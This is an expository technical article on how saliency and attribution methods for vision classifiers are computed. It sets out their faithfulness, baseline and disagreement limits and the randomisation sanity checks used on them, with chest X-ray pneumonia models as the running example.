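# Limits of Saliency and Attribution Explanations in Safety-Critical Vision Systems

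## What saliency maps are and where safety-critical vision uses them

A saliency map is a heat map over an image, meant to show which parts of the image led a trained vision model to its output. The colours represent an attribution, which is a score for how much each input feature (a pixel, a patch or a larger region) contributed to one output. Software computes the attribution after training without changing the model, so the map is a post-hoc explanation. Saliency maps are used heavily in medical imaging. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) lists applications to chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and brain scans. Developers of driving systems and robots also use saliency maps.

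A hospital's chest X-ray classifier might give a film a score of 0.93 for pneumonia, with a heat map showing a red patch on the lower right lung. A radiologist can be certain only that the formula behind the map gave large values there. Concluding that the score depended on that part of the film requires evidence about the method that drew the map. Many radiologists will also assume that the model responded to the cloudy tissue inside the patch, but the map shows only a location, which also contains ribs, detector noise and perhaps an electrode. Whether the patient has pneumonia at that spot is a medical question that no account of the model's arithmetic can settle.

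The caution is warranted because classifiers sometimes reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, mention models that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens in the X-ray. Such a token is a spurious cue, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. A red patch on the lung in a saliency map would be reassuring if it ruled out reliance on the token, but whether it does depends on how the software computed the map.

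### How the methods compute a map

Let $x$ be the image, $x_i$ one of its pixels, and $S_c(x)$ the model's score for class $c$, here pneumonia. A forward pass runs the model once on an image. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the score back to the pixels to compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel.

The simplest map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but in the neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. The map takes their size, with the maximum over the colour channels $k$:

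$$M_i = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,k}} \right|$$

A gradient saliency map is computed in one backward pass. A bright pixel in the map means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is a broader claim than the formula supports.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value brings the map closer to a statement about contribution:

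$$M_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network, it is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. The extra multiplication adds almost no computation, but it gives any pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0, whatever the model did with it. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. The map can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. Healthy lung is dark on an X-ray, so if the software codes black as 0, the product dims the organ being examined.

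Smilkov and colleagues were mainly after a different defect, the speckle that makes raw gradient maps hard to read. They suspected that the derivative jumps about between images that look identical to a person, and so they averaged it. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the image $n$ times, computes a map for each copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

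In the experiments, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values worked well and results changed little beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 backward passes. The average describes a neighbourhood of images around the film on the screen, which is slightly different from describing that film alone.

Gradients also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. (ReLU, the commonest building block of these networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.) The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands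 for "feature absent", often a black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the image and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The original paper argued for the method from axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found counterexamples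 to its uniqueness claims, and they supply four characterisations of their own. None of these results determines which baseline to use. With a black baseline, black pixels again get zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU only where the unit's input $a$ was positive on the forward pass. The guided version also blocks it wherever the incoming gradient is negative. With $R^{l+1}$ for the signal that arrives at layer $l$ from above, the signal that goes on down is

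$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[a^{l} > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0] \cdot R^{l+1}$$

The method requires only one backward pass and produces sharp images. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient, so a bright pixel no longer means that changing it slightly would change the score.

Bhati and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the most popular methods in medical imaging, and it is the usual source of soft red blobs over organs. It works on the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^f$, coarse grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per feature map, add up the weighted grids and drop the negative values:

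$$\alpha^f = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^f_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_f \alpha^f A^f \Big)$$

This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For the VGG network, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. Software stretches the map to the size of the image, which gives the patch on the lung its smooth outline.

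Draelos and Carin object to the averaging. Suppose that the network's last layer is linear, that a feature map has the value 2 in two cells, and that the gradient is +3 at the left cell and −1 at the right. The left cell raised the score and the right cell lowered it. The average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM paints both cells the same. HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell before it adds anything up, for about the same cost:

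$$M = \sum_f \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^f} \odot A^f$$

That gives 6 on the left and −2 on the right. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer marks only the locations that raised the class score. If the network averages each feature map just before the fully connected layer, as the common ResNet models do, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. However, the proof applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, not to image pixels. Each cell draws on a wide area of the image, but the stretched map places it over one small block.

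Other methods need no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The drop in score serves as the map:

$$M(p) = S_c(x) - S_c\big(x^{(p)}\big)$$

where $x^{(p)}$ is the image with the square at position $p$. Every position costs a forward pass, and a 64-pixel square that moves in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image has 441 of them. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dims random combinations of regions and defines a pixel's importance as the average score over the masks $m$ that leave it visible:

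$$M_i \approx \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[m_i]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot m_n) \, m_{n,i}$$

The RISE experiments used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Occlusion and RISE have the advantage of measuring actual changes in the model's output, but they measure them on partly masked images, which may be unlike any in the model's training data.

LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cuts the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, runs the model on each variant $z$, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the scores, with more weight on variants close to the original:

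$$\arg\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \big( S_c(z) - g(z') \big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ lists which superpixels are present, $D$ is a distance between images, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and $\Omega$ limits how many superpixels the explanation may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the map. Producing one explanation for the Inception network took around ten minutes in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no set of superpixels can explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. The same limit would apply to an X-ray classifier that responded to the overall exposure of the film.

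SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features join the image one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big) \Big]$$

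where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(P)$ is the expected output when the model has only the features in $P$. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) reads the values as the steps from the average prediction to the actual one. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, so practitioners group pixels into superpixels and estimate from samples. Kernel SHAP does this with a regression much like LIME's.

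Attribution methods can disagree even when their results are computed exactly. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and the input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, the change in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the example, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

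Vision transformers have a map of their own. These models cut the image into patches, and in each layer every patch draws information from the others according to weights known as attention. Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives each layer's factor for vision transformers as an even mixture of $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, the average attention at layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$, which accounts for the path by which each patch's own content bypasses the attention step:

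$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The map is the row of $R$ that belongs to the classification token, an extra input from which the model computes its scores. It requires no backward pass, and the computation grows with the number of layers and the square of the number of patches. But the formula doesn't include the class score, so the map is the same for "pneumonia" and "healthy". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout describes propagation through attention, not exactly what happens to the model's hidden states. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe rollout as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification.

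Every method ends by converting its values to colours, and this step can mislead. Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice between signed and absolute values, and the treatment of a few extreme pixels, can change the overall impression a map gives. Grad-CAM software usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so any image with some positive evidence will show a bright red spot, however little that spot added to the score.

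### Three jobs for a map

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) review driving research in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* and name three groups who want explanations: developers who debug the system, users who need to match their trust to what it can do, and the assurance companies and regulators who audit it. The same division applies in hospitals. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* that what makes an explanation good depends on its use, and the harm from a bad one varies at least as much.

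Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model. If the map highlights the same corner on film after film, the developer can paint over the metal token in that corner, run the model again and see whether the score changes. A false lead wastes an afternoon, but missing a real cue is worse because the model goes to the next stage with the fault uncorrected. Tests on films from other hospitals may still catch it.

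An assessor has to judge whether a model may go into use, often based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Saliency maps may form part of that evidence, but each map explains a single prediction, while the assessor has to consider every image the model will receive. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as the difference between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. They propose explaining a selection of cases, which helps to the extent that the selection is representative. If the maps wrongly reassure the assessor, the mistake affects every hospital that installs the product, and nobody has much reason to look again. Maps that raise a false alarm can keep a sound model out of use.

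Saliency maps can also be shown to the person using the system. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a map could inform a doctor which part of an image led to a recommendation, so that the doctor can compensate for the model's weaknesses. The doctor sees one map for one patient, perhaps for a few seconds, and cannot rerun the model with the token covered. The operator of a vehicle or a robot may have even less time. An error therefore affects the decision immediately. A convincing map can lead the user to follow the model when it is wrong (over-reliance), and a messy map can lead the user to reject the model when it is right (under-reliance).

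A saliency method can suit one job but not another. If nine in ten of its alarms are false, a developer may still find the tenth useful, but few clinicians would accept that many false alarms on their screens.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how well a map marks the regions that drive the model's output and no others. Those regions need not be medically relevant, so if the metal token drove the score, a map that marks the token is faithful. Plausibility is how right a map looks to a person, regardless of what the model did. Stability is how well a map stays the same when something changes that should not matter, such as invisible noise in the image, a setting of the explanation software, or the random start of the training run.

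A map can be faithful, plausible or stable without having either of the other two qualities. If the classifier responds to scattered specks of detector noise, a map that marks exactly those specks is faithful, but it looks absurd to a radiologist and changes with the next exposure of the same patient because the specks move. (Smilkov and colleagues leave open whether some of the speckle in gradient maps is of this kind.) If the classifier responds to the metal token, and LIME, run with too few samples, marks the left lung on one run and the right lung on the next, either map may look plausible, but neither is faithful and the method is unstable. A broken program that shades the same strip along the bottom edge of every film produces maps that are stable but neither faithful nor plausible.

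Plausibility is the easiest of the three to check, since a person only has to look, but Petsiuk and colleagues explain why it cannot stand in for faithfulness. If a model recognises a car partly from the road beneath it, a test that rewards maps for staying inside a hand-drawn box around the car will penalise a map that correctly includes the road. Poolpol and colleagues note that a heat map may sit on a lesion although changes to the lesion barely affect the prediction, and that a faithful map may be of no clinical use because the model relies on a confounder.

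Three failures matter most for safety. The first is the spurious explanation, a map that marks something the model did not rely on or leaves out something it did. This is a fault in the map, whereas a spurious cue is a fault in what the model learned. If the metal token drove the score, a map that marks the token exposes a spurious cue, while a map that marks only lung conceals it. The second is instability. If two runs of the same software produce different maps for the same film, an assessor has no grounds for citing either.

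Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and reliance is how far their decisions follow its output. A plausible saliency map can lead a person to overtrust the model, meaning to trust it more than its record justifies, and so to rely on it more. Researchers have tested this possibility in trials with readers of chest X-rays. Better maps would not remove the danger altogether, because a model can respond to the right part of the lung and still give the wrong answer. A faithful, stable map would then highlight the right area and make the wrong answer look credible.

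## Deciding what question the map has to answer

People who ask for a saliency map usually want to know which pixels mattered. That can mean several questions, which have different answers even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a classifier computes $f(a, b) = 3a + b$, where $a$ is the brightness of the metal token in the corner of the film and $b$ is the amount of cloudy tissue in the lung. One patient's film has $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, so the score is 7.

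The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the token first. Integrated Gradients gives (3, 4) with the baseline (0, 0), which ranks the lung first, and (0, 4) with the baseline (1, 0), which assigns the token nothing. All three results are correct. The gradient is the rise in the score per unit of each input. The baseline (0, 0) represents a film with no token and a clear lung. The patient's film scores 7 points higher, and the token accounts for 3 of those points and the cloudy tissue for 4. The baseline (1, 0) represents a film with the same token and a clear lung, so the token cannot explain any of the difference in score between that film and the patient's.

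An assessor checking whether the model relies on the token needs to see the 3. A map computed from the baseline (1, 0) would be correct but would hide it.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) takes coefficient times value as the ideal attribution for a linear model, here (3, 4). This convention is sensible, but it assumes a baseline of zero, and nothing in a linear model makes zero special.

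### What each baseline leaves out

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one changed the sign of most attributions for the same model and input. They regard this as correct behaviour, because different baselines answer different questions. They see a fault only when someone fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution.

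That puts the burden on whoever picks the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so the map hides whatever the image shares with the baseline. A large, diffuse opacity in the lung gets little credit with a blurred baseline because blurring barely changes it, while a small, sharp token disappears in the blur and can get a lot. An average of the hospital's own films can hide the token instead. If the radiographers always tape it in the same corner, the average film contains it too, and the map will show almost nothing there. Some methods average the attributions over many reference films. In the two-input model, the token then keeps credit in proportion to the share of reference films that lack it.

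*Explainable AI needs formalization* separates two other questions that are easy to confuse with these: what a model uses, and what is statistically associated with the disease. Suppose the detector adds a background haze that varies from film to film. A strip of empty film beside the patient records only the haze, so a good model subtracts it from its reading of the lung. The model uses the strip even though it has no association with pneumonia, since haze is equally common in sick and healthy patients. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give suppressors non-zero importance. This is correct for a developer who asks what the model uses, but it would direct a clinician looking for signs of disease to empty film.

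A highlighted location also doesn't show which property of that location mattered. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution maps for electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, the bump in the trace as the heart's ventricles recover. The model may have responded to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval it ends, and a cardiologist would treat these differently.

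### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

Integrated Gradients and SHAP owe much of their standing to two mathematical properties. One is completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, $f(x) - f(x')$. (SHAP usually replaces $f(x')$ with an average over reference inputs.) The other is linearity. An attribution method $\phi$ is linear if the attribution of a combination of models is the same combination of their attributions:

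$$\phi(x, f + \lambda g) = \phi(x, f) + \lambda\, \phi(x, g)$$

A radiologist may want to know why the model scored pneumonia higher than fluid around the lung. A map for pneumonia alone cannot show this, because the same patch may raise both scores. *CASE* (2025) compared each method's maps for a model's two leading classes and found that, on the VGG network, the two maps overlapped by more than half for most methods. With a linear method, subtracting one class's signed map from the other's gives exactly the attribution of the difference in scores. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so subtracting its maps does not give that attribution.

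Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves near the image being explained, even though each property seems desirable.

Even for a function of one input, a complete attribution method cannot show whether slightly more of the feature would raise the score. Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, and explain both at $x = 1$ from the baseline 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is $+1$, while the slope of $g$, which is $3 - 4x$, is $-1$. Slightly increasing the feature would therefore raise the score for $f$ and lower it for $g$, even though the attributions are identical.

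The theorem gives "random guessing" an exact meaning. Suppose a reader has some rule for turning an attribution into a yes or a no about whether the model has a certain property. The rule may involve tossing a coin. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a yes among all models in the class that have the property, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a no among all those that lack it. Someone who ignores the map and says yes with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which add up to 1. For complete and linear methods, no rule does better:

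$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof uses two models with identical attributions, one with the property and one without. Any rule based only on the attributions returns "yes" for both with the same probability $q$. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

Finding the pair takes most of the work. For one input, $f$ and $g$ are enough. For many inputs, the model can be a sum of one-input functions, $\sum_j h_j(x_j)$. By linearity, its attribution is the sum of the attributions for the separate functions, and input $j$ receives $h_j(x_j) - h_j(x'_j)$. Replacing $h_j$ with any other function that has the same values at $x_j$ and $x'_j$ therefore leaves the map unchanged. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves the formula for the separate functions under one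 further condition, that an input the model ignores gets zero. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a fixed baseline both meet this condition.

This construction needs a baseline outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, which leaves room for the model's output to change slope between the baseline and the image. It also needs a class of models that can make such a change. Bilodeau and colleagues call these classes moderately rich. Neural networks easily qualify, since two ReLU units are enough to make a rising line turn downwards. Linear models do not qualify because their slope is constant, so anyone who knows the attribution and the distance from the baseline can calculate it.

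The theorem covers three common uses of maps: describing the model's behaviour near one input, identifying spurious features, and finding a change to the input that would alter the outcome (recourse). In the case of spurious features, the function $\min(2x, 1)$ gets an attribution of 1 at $x = 1$, although the score is flat from $x = 0.5$ upwards, so a small change to the feature does nothing. The function $4x(1 - x)$ gets an attribution of 0 at the same point, where its slope is $-4$. A region's brightness may therefore not show how much a small change there would affect the score.

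The theorem concerns only what a reader can infer about a model from one method's output. Sarpong and Commey present it more broadly, as a proof that no method can combine linearity and completeness with a kind of faithfulness, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. Integrated Gradients still gives a valid answer to the question of how to divide the total difference from the baseline. The theorem also does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE. The gradient immediately distinguishes $f$ from $g$, but this is not a reason to recommend it in general, because it describes only an infinitesimal change. Grad-CAM has no comparable guarantee for any change to the pixels.

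### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the task. The user decides which behaviour matters, then runs the model on inputs that show whether it occurs. A developer who worries that the pneumonia score would fall below the alarm threshold without the metal token can paint over the token and run the model again. That takes two forward passes per film, or 1,000 for a sample of 500 films.

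Open-ended questions take far more computation to answer. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and covering every possible pair in turn would take more than a billion runs of the model. The developer has to choose a few regions to test, which requires somebody to suspect them already. A map can still suggest regions to test, but this is a much weaker role than proving that they matter.

Direct queries can also correct a misreading of a complete map. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removing $x_1$ has the same effect, so occlusion scores the inputs (1, 1), which adds up to twice the actual change. The occlusion result is therefore right for an assessor who wants to know what happens when one input is removed, but not for one who wants to divide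 the total change among the inputs.

The user still has to decide what replaces the missing region. Filling it with black, grey or painted-in ordinary background is a different intervention in each case. Like occlusion and deletion tests, direct queries can also produce images unlike those the model was trained on.

### When methods disagree on the same image

Conflicting maps are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these criteria.

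They then applied six attribution methods to a ResNet-18 network and 1,449 photographs. On these images, some pairs of methods agreed much more than others. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

LIME and Kernel SHAP work in much the same way, and they scored regions taken from annotated object outlines, which left far fewer items to rank than pixels would have. Their agreement shows mainly that two similar procedures give similar results. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad measure different quantities. SmoothGrad averages slopes, while Integrated Gradients multiplies an average slope by the distance from a baseline to get a contribution. On a table of criminal records with seven features, Krishna and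 colleagues found strong agreement between the gradient and SmoothGrad, and between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but strong disagreement across the two pairs. One would expect this pattern if much of the conflict between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad came from comparing slopes with contributions.

More recent vision studies also have mixed results. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared maps from a single ResNet-50 network on thousands of images. They measured overlap as the area two maps share divided by the total area they cover. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME maps was often below 0.4. Two patches of equal size with an overlap of 0.4 share about 57 per cent of their area, so the maps need not highlight different objects, but they differ too much for an assessor to use the outline of one as evidence. Somani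 and Prasad wanted maps that cover whole objects, as a starting point for segmentation, and a map can be faithful without doing that. Their comparison between methods does not depend on this aim, but it does depend on where they cut off each map.

Methods with similar designs agree more closely. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared RISE with HSIC, another method that perturbs the image, across several vision models. The brightest point of the HSIC map nearly always fell in a high-scoring part of the RISE map, with median scores between 0.889 and 0.949. The rest of the maps matched less closely. Using HSIC instead of RISE to score where human participants had clicked lowered one vision transformer's score from 0.860 to 0.738. In these tests, a user could rely on either method to find the main spot, but the choice of method would matter for finding a boundary or getting a precise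 score.

Krishna and colleagues studied how practitioners choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 people pairs of them and asking which they would rely on. In about a third of cases the participants chose a method for its theory or publication date, and in another third they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible maps and tends to discard the map that reveals an unexpected cue. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the conflicts in which it appeared, but gradient times input in only 7 per cent. Fourteen participants said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle the matter, and only two proposed measuring fidelity to the model. The paper's often-quoted figure of 86 per cent without a principled method therefore refers to 12 of these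 14 people, and it indicates common habits rather than providing an estimate for the profession. Somani and Prasad observe that many segmentation pipelines use a single method, often Grad-CAM, so their users never see the conflict.

Sarpong and Commey propose a more orderly procedure. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature, pixels or regions. The user then compares the methods' baselines and how each defines an absent feature. Finally, the user runs each method with more computation to see how much of the difference is approximation error. They count a conflict as substantive only if it remains after all three steps. A comparison of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad would end at the second step, where the user would conclude that they have to choose which question to answer.

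Another response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to make agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much their models' explanations conflict. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement that a developer has trained for is poor evidence that either map is right. Even methods that agree without such training can fail to show which way the score will move. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, for example, both give 1 for $f(x) = x$ and for $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$.

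### Does the worst case describe trained networks?

Defenders of attribution maps can reasonably reply that the impossibility theorem uses worst-case sensitivity and specificity, so one unfavorable pair of models in the class is enough to bring their sum down to 1. A network trained on chest X-rays may be nothing like $g$. If its output changes gradually between the baseline and the image, the attribution could be a good guide to the slope.

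The one-input example shows what "gently" has to mean. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size between 0 and 1, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\left| f'(1) - \big(f(1) - f(0)\big) \right| \le \frac{M}{2}$$

An attribution of 1 therefore guarantees a positive slope whenever $M$ is below 2. The second derivative of $g$ is $-4$, which is just large enough in magnitude to allow the gap of 2 between its attribution and its slope. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a similar result for any number of inputs. They consider complete, linear methods that give ignored inputs zero attribution and respond steadily to small changes in the model. For a smooth model, the attribution from any such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The model's curvature limits the size of this remainder, but the limit also grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of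 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the limit may be too loose to be useful for real images.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. Gradients are completely uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and even about straight lines with tiny wiggles, because a wiggle can give the gradient any value without visibly changing the predictions. Gradients become informative once there is a limit on how large they can be and how fast they can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but becomes informative when their depth is limited. Günther and colleagues prove this for tabular data and leave images to future work, but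 note that image models trained to resist small perturbations often have gradients that people find easier to interpret.

So the theorem does not show whether maps succeed or fail on typical trained networks. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on trained image models, they found near-chance performance on the tasks they set, which is harder to dismiss than a contrived pair of functions. They also prove an average-case result, but any average depends on an assumption about how likely each model is, and no one knows that distribution for trained networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking correlated features when several models are equally good, which is relevant to stability.

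An experiment could decide the matter for a given use. A hospital or manufacturer would take models of the kind it intends to deploy, some trained on films with the token and some without, and choose one yes-or-no question, such as whether covering the token moves the score by more than 0.1. It would query the models directly to get the true answers. Readers would then predict those answers from the maps alone, following a rule written down in advance. If sensitivity and specificity, averaged over films and models, add up to well over 1, the map carries useful information for that question, that baseline and that kind of network. A sum near 1 would mean that the readers did about as well as chance. Measuring how much the gradient changes along the path from the baseline to the image would help to explain the result and give some idea of whether it is likely to hold for the next model.

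The table below lists methods whose formulas address each question, but each method's accuracy on a particular network has to be tested.

| Question | Methods that can address it | What the user must fix or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Would a slight change to this pixel raise or lower the score? | Signed gradient; SmoothGrad on signed gradients, for an average over nearby images | The answer covers small changes only |
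| How much of the difference from a reference image belongs to each region? | Integrated Gradients; SHAP | The baseline, and a convention for sharing credit between regions that act together |
| What happens to the score if this region disappears? | Occlusion; a direct query | What replaces the region |
| Which regions keep the score high when much of the image is missing? | RISE; LIME as a linear approximation | The size of the regions and how the method hides them |
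| Which cells of the last convolutional layer raised the score? | HiResCAM, for networks that end in one fully connected layer; Grad-CAM where the two coincide | Cells do not correspond exactly to image pixels |
| Why this class and not that one? | Difference between signed gradient, Integrated Gradients or SHAP maps; occlusion applied to the difference in scores | The competing class, and the same baseline for both |
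| What about the region mattered: its texture, shape or brightness? | No map; controlled edits to the image | Which properties to vary |
| Does the region have a connection with the disease? | No map; clinical data | The patient population |
| Will the model behave this way on other patients? | No single map; direct queries on a representative sample | The sample and the behaviour to check |

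## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

A map can come from a formula that suits the question and still show nothing about what the network learned. If a developer replaced every weight in the pneumonia classifier with a random number, its scores would become meaningless, and any map that explained the old scores should become unrecognizable. Yet several popular methods produce nearly the same map after the weights are randomized.

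In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed a test of whether a saliency map depends on the trained model. At the time, researchers often relied on visual appeal to guide the design of new methods.

### How the randomisation tests work

The weight test starts with a trained network, an image and its map. The tester replaces the weights in the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random ones and recomputes the map for the same image and class. The tester then randomises each lower layer in turn, keeping the earlier changes, until no learned weights remain. This procedure, called cascading randomisation, took 17 steps on Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photographs. In the layer-by-layer version, the tester randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

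In the label test, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95 per cent of the shuffled training set right. This network can only have memorised its images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The tester then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

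Both tests need a measure of how alike two maps are, such as the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by value and correlates the two sets of ranks. The tester can keep the signs of the attributions or take absolute values first. If randomisation flips the signs of a random half of the attributions but leaves their magnitudes unchanged, the correlation is 1 with absolute values and about 0 with the signs kept.

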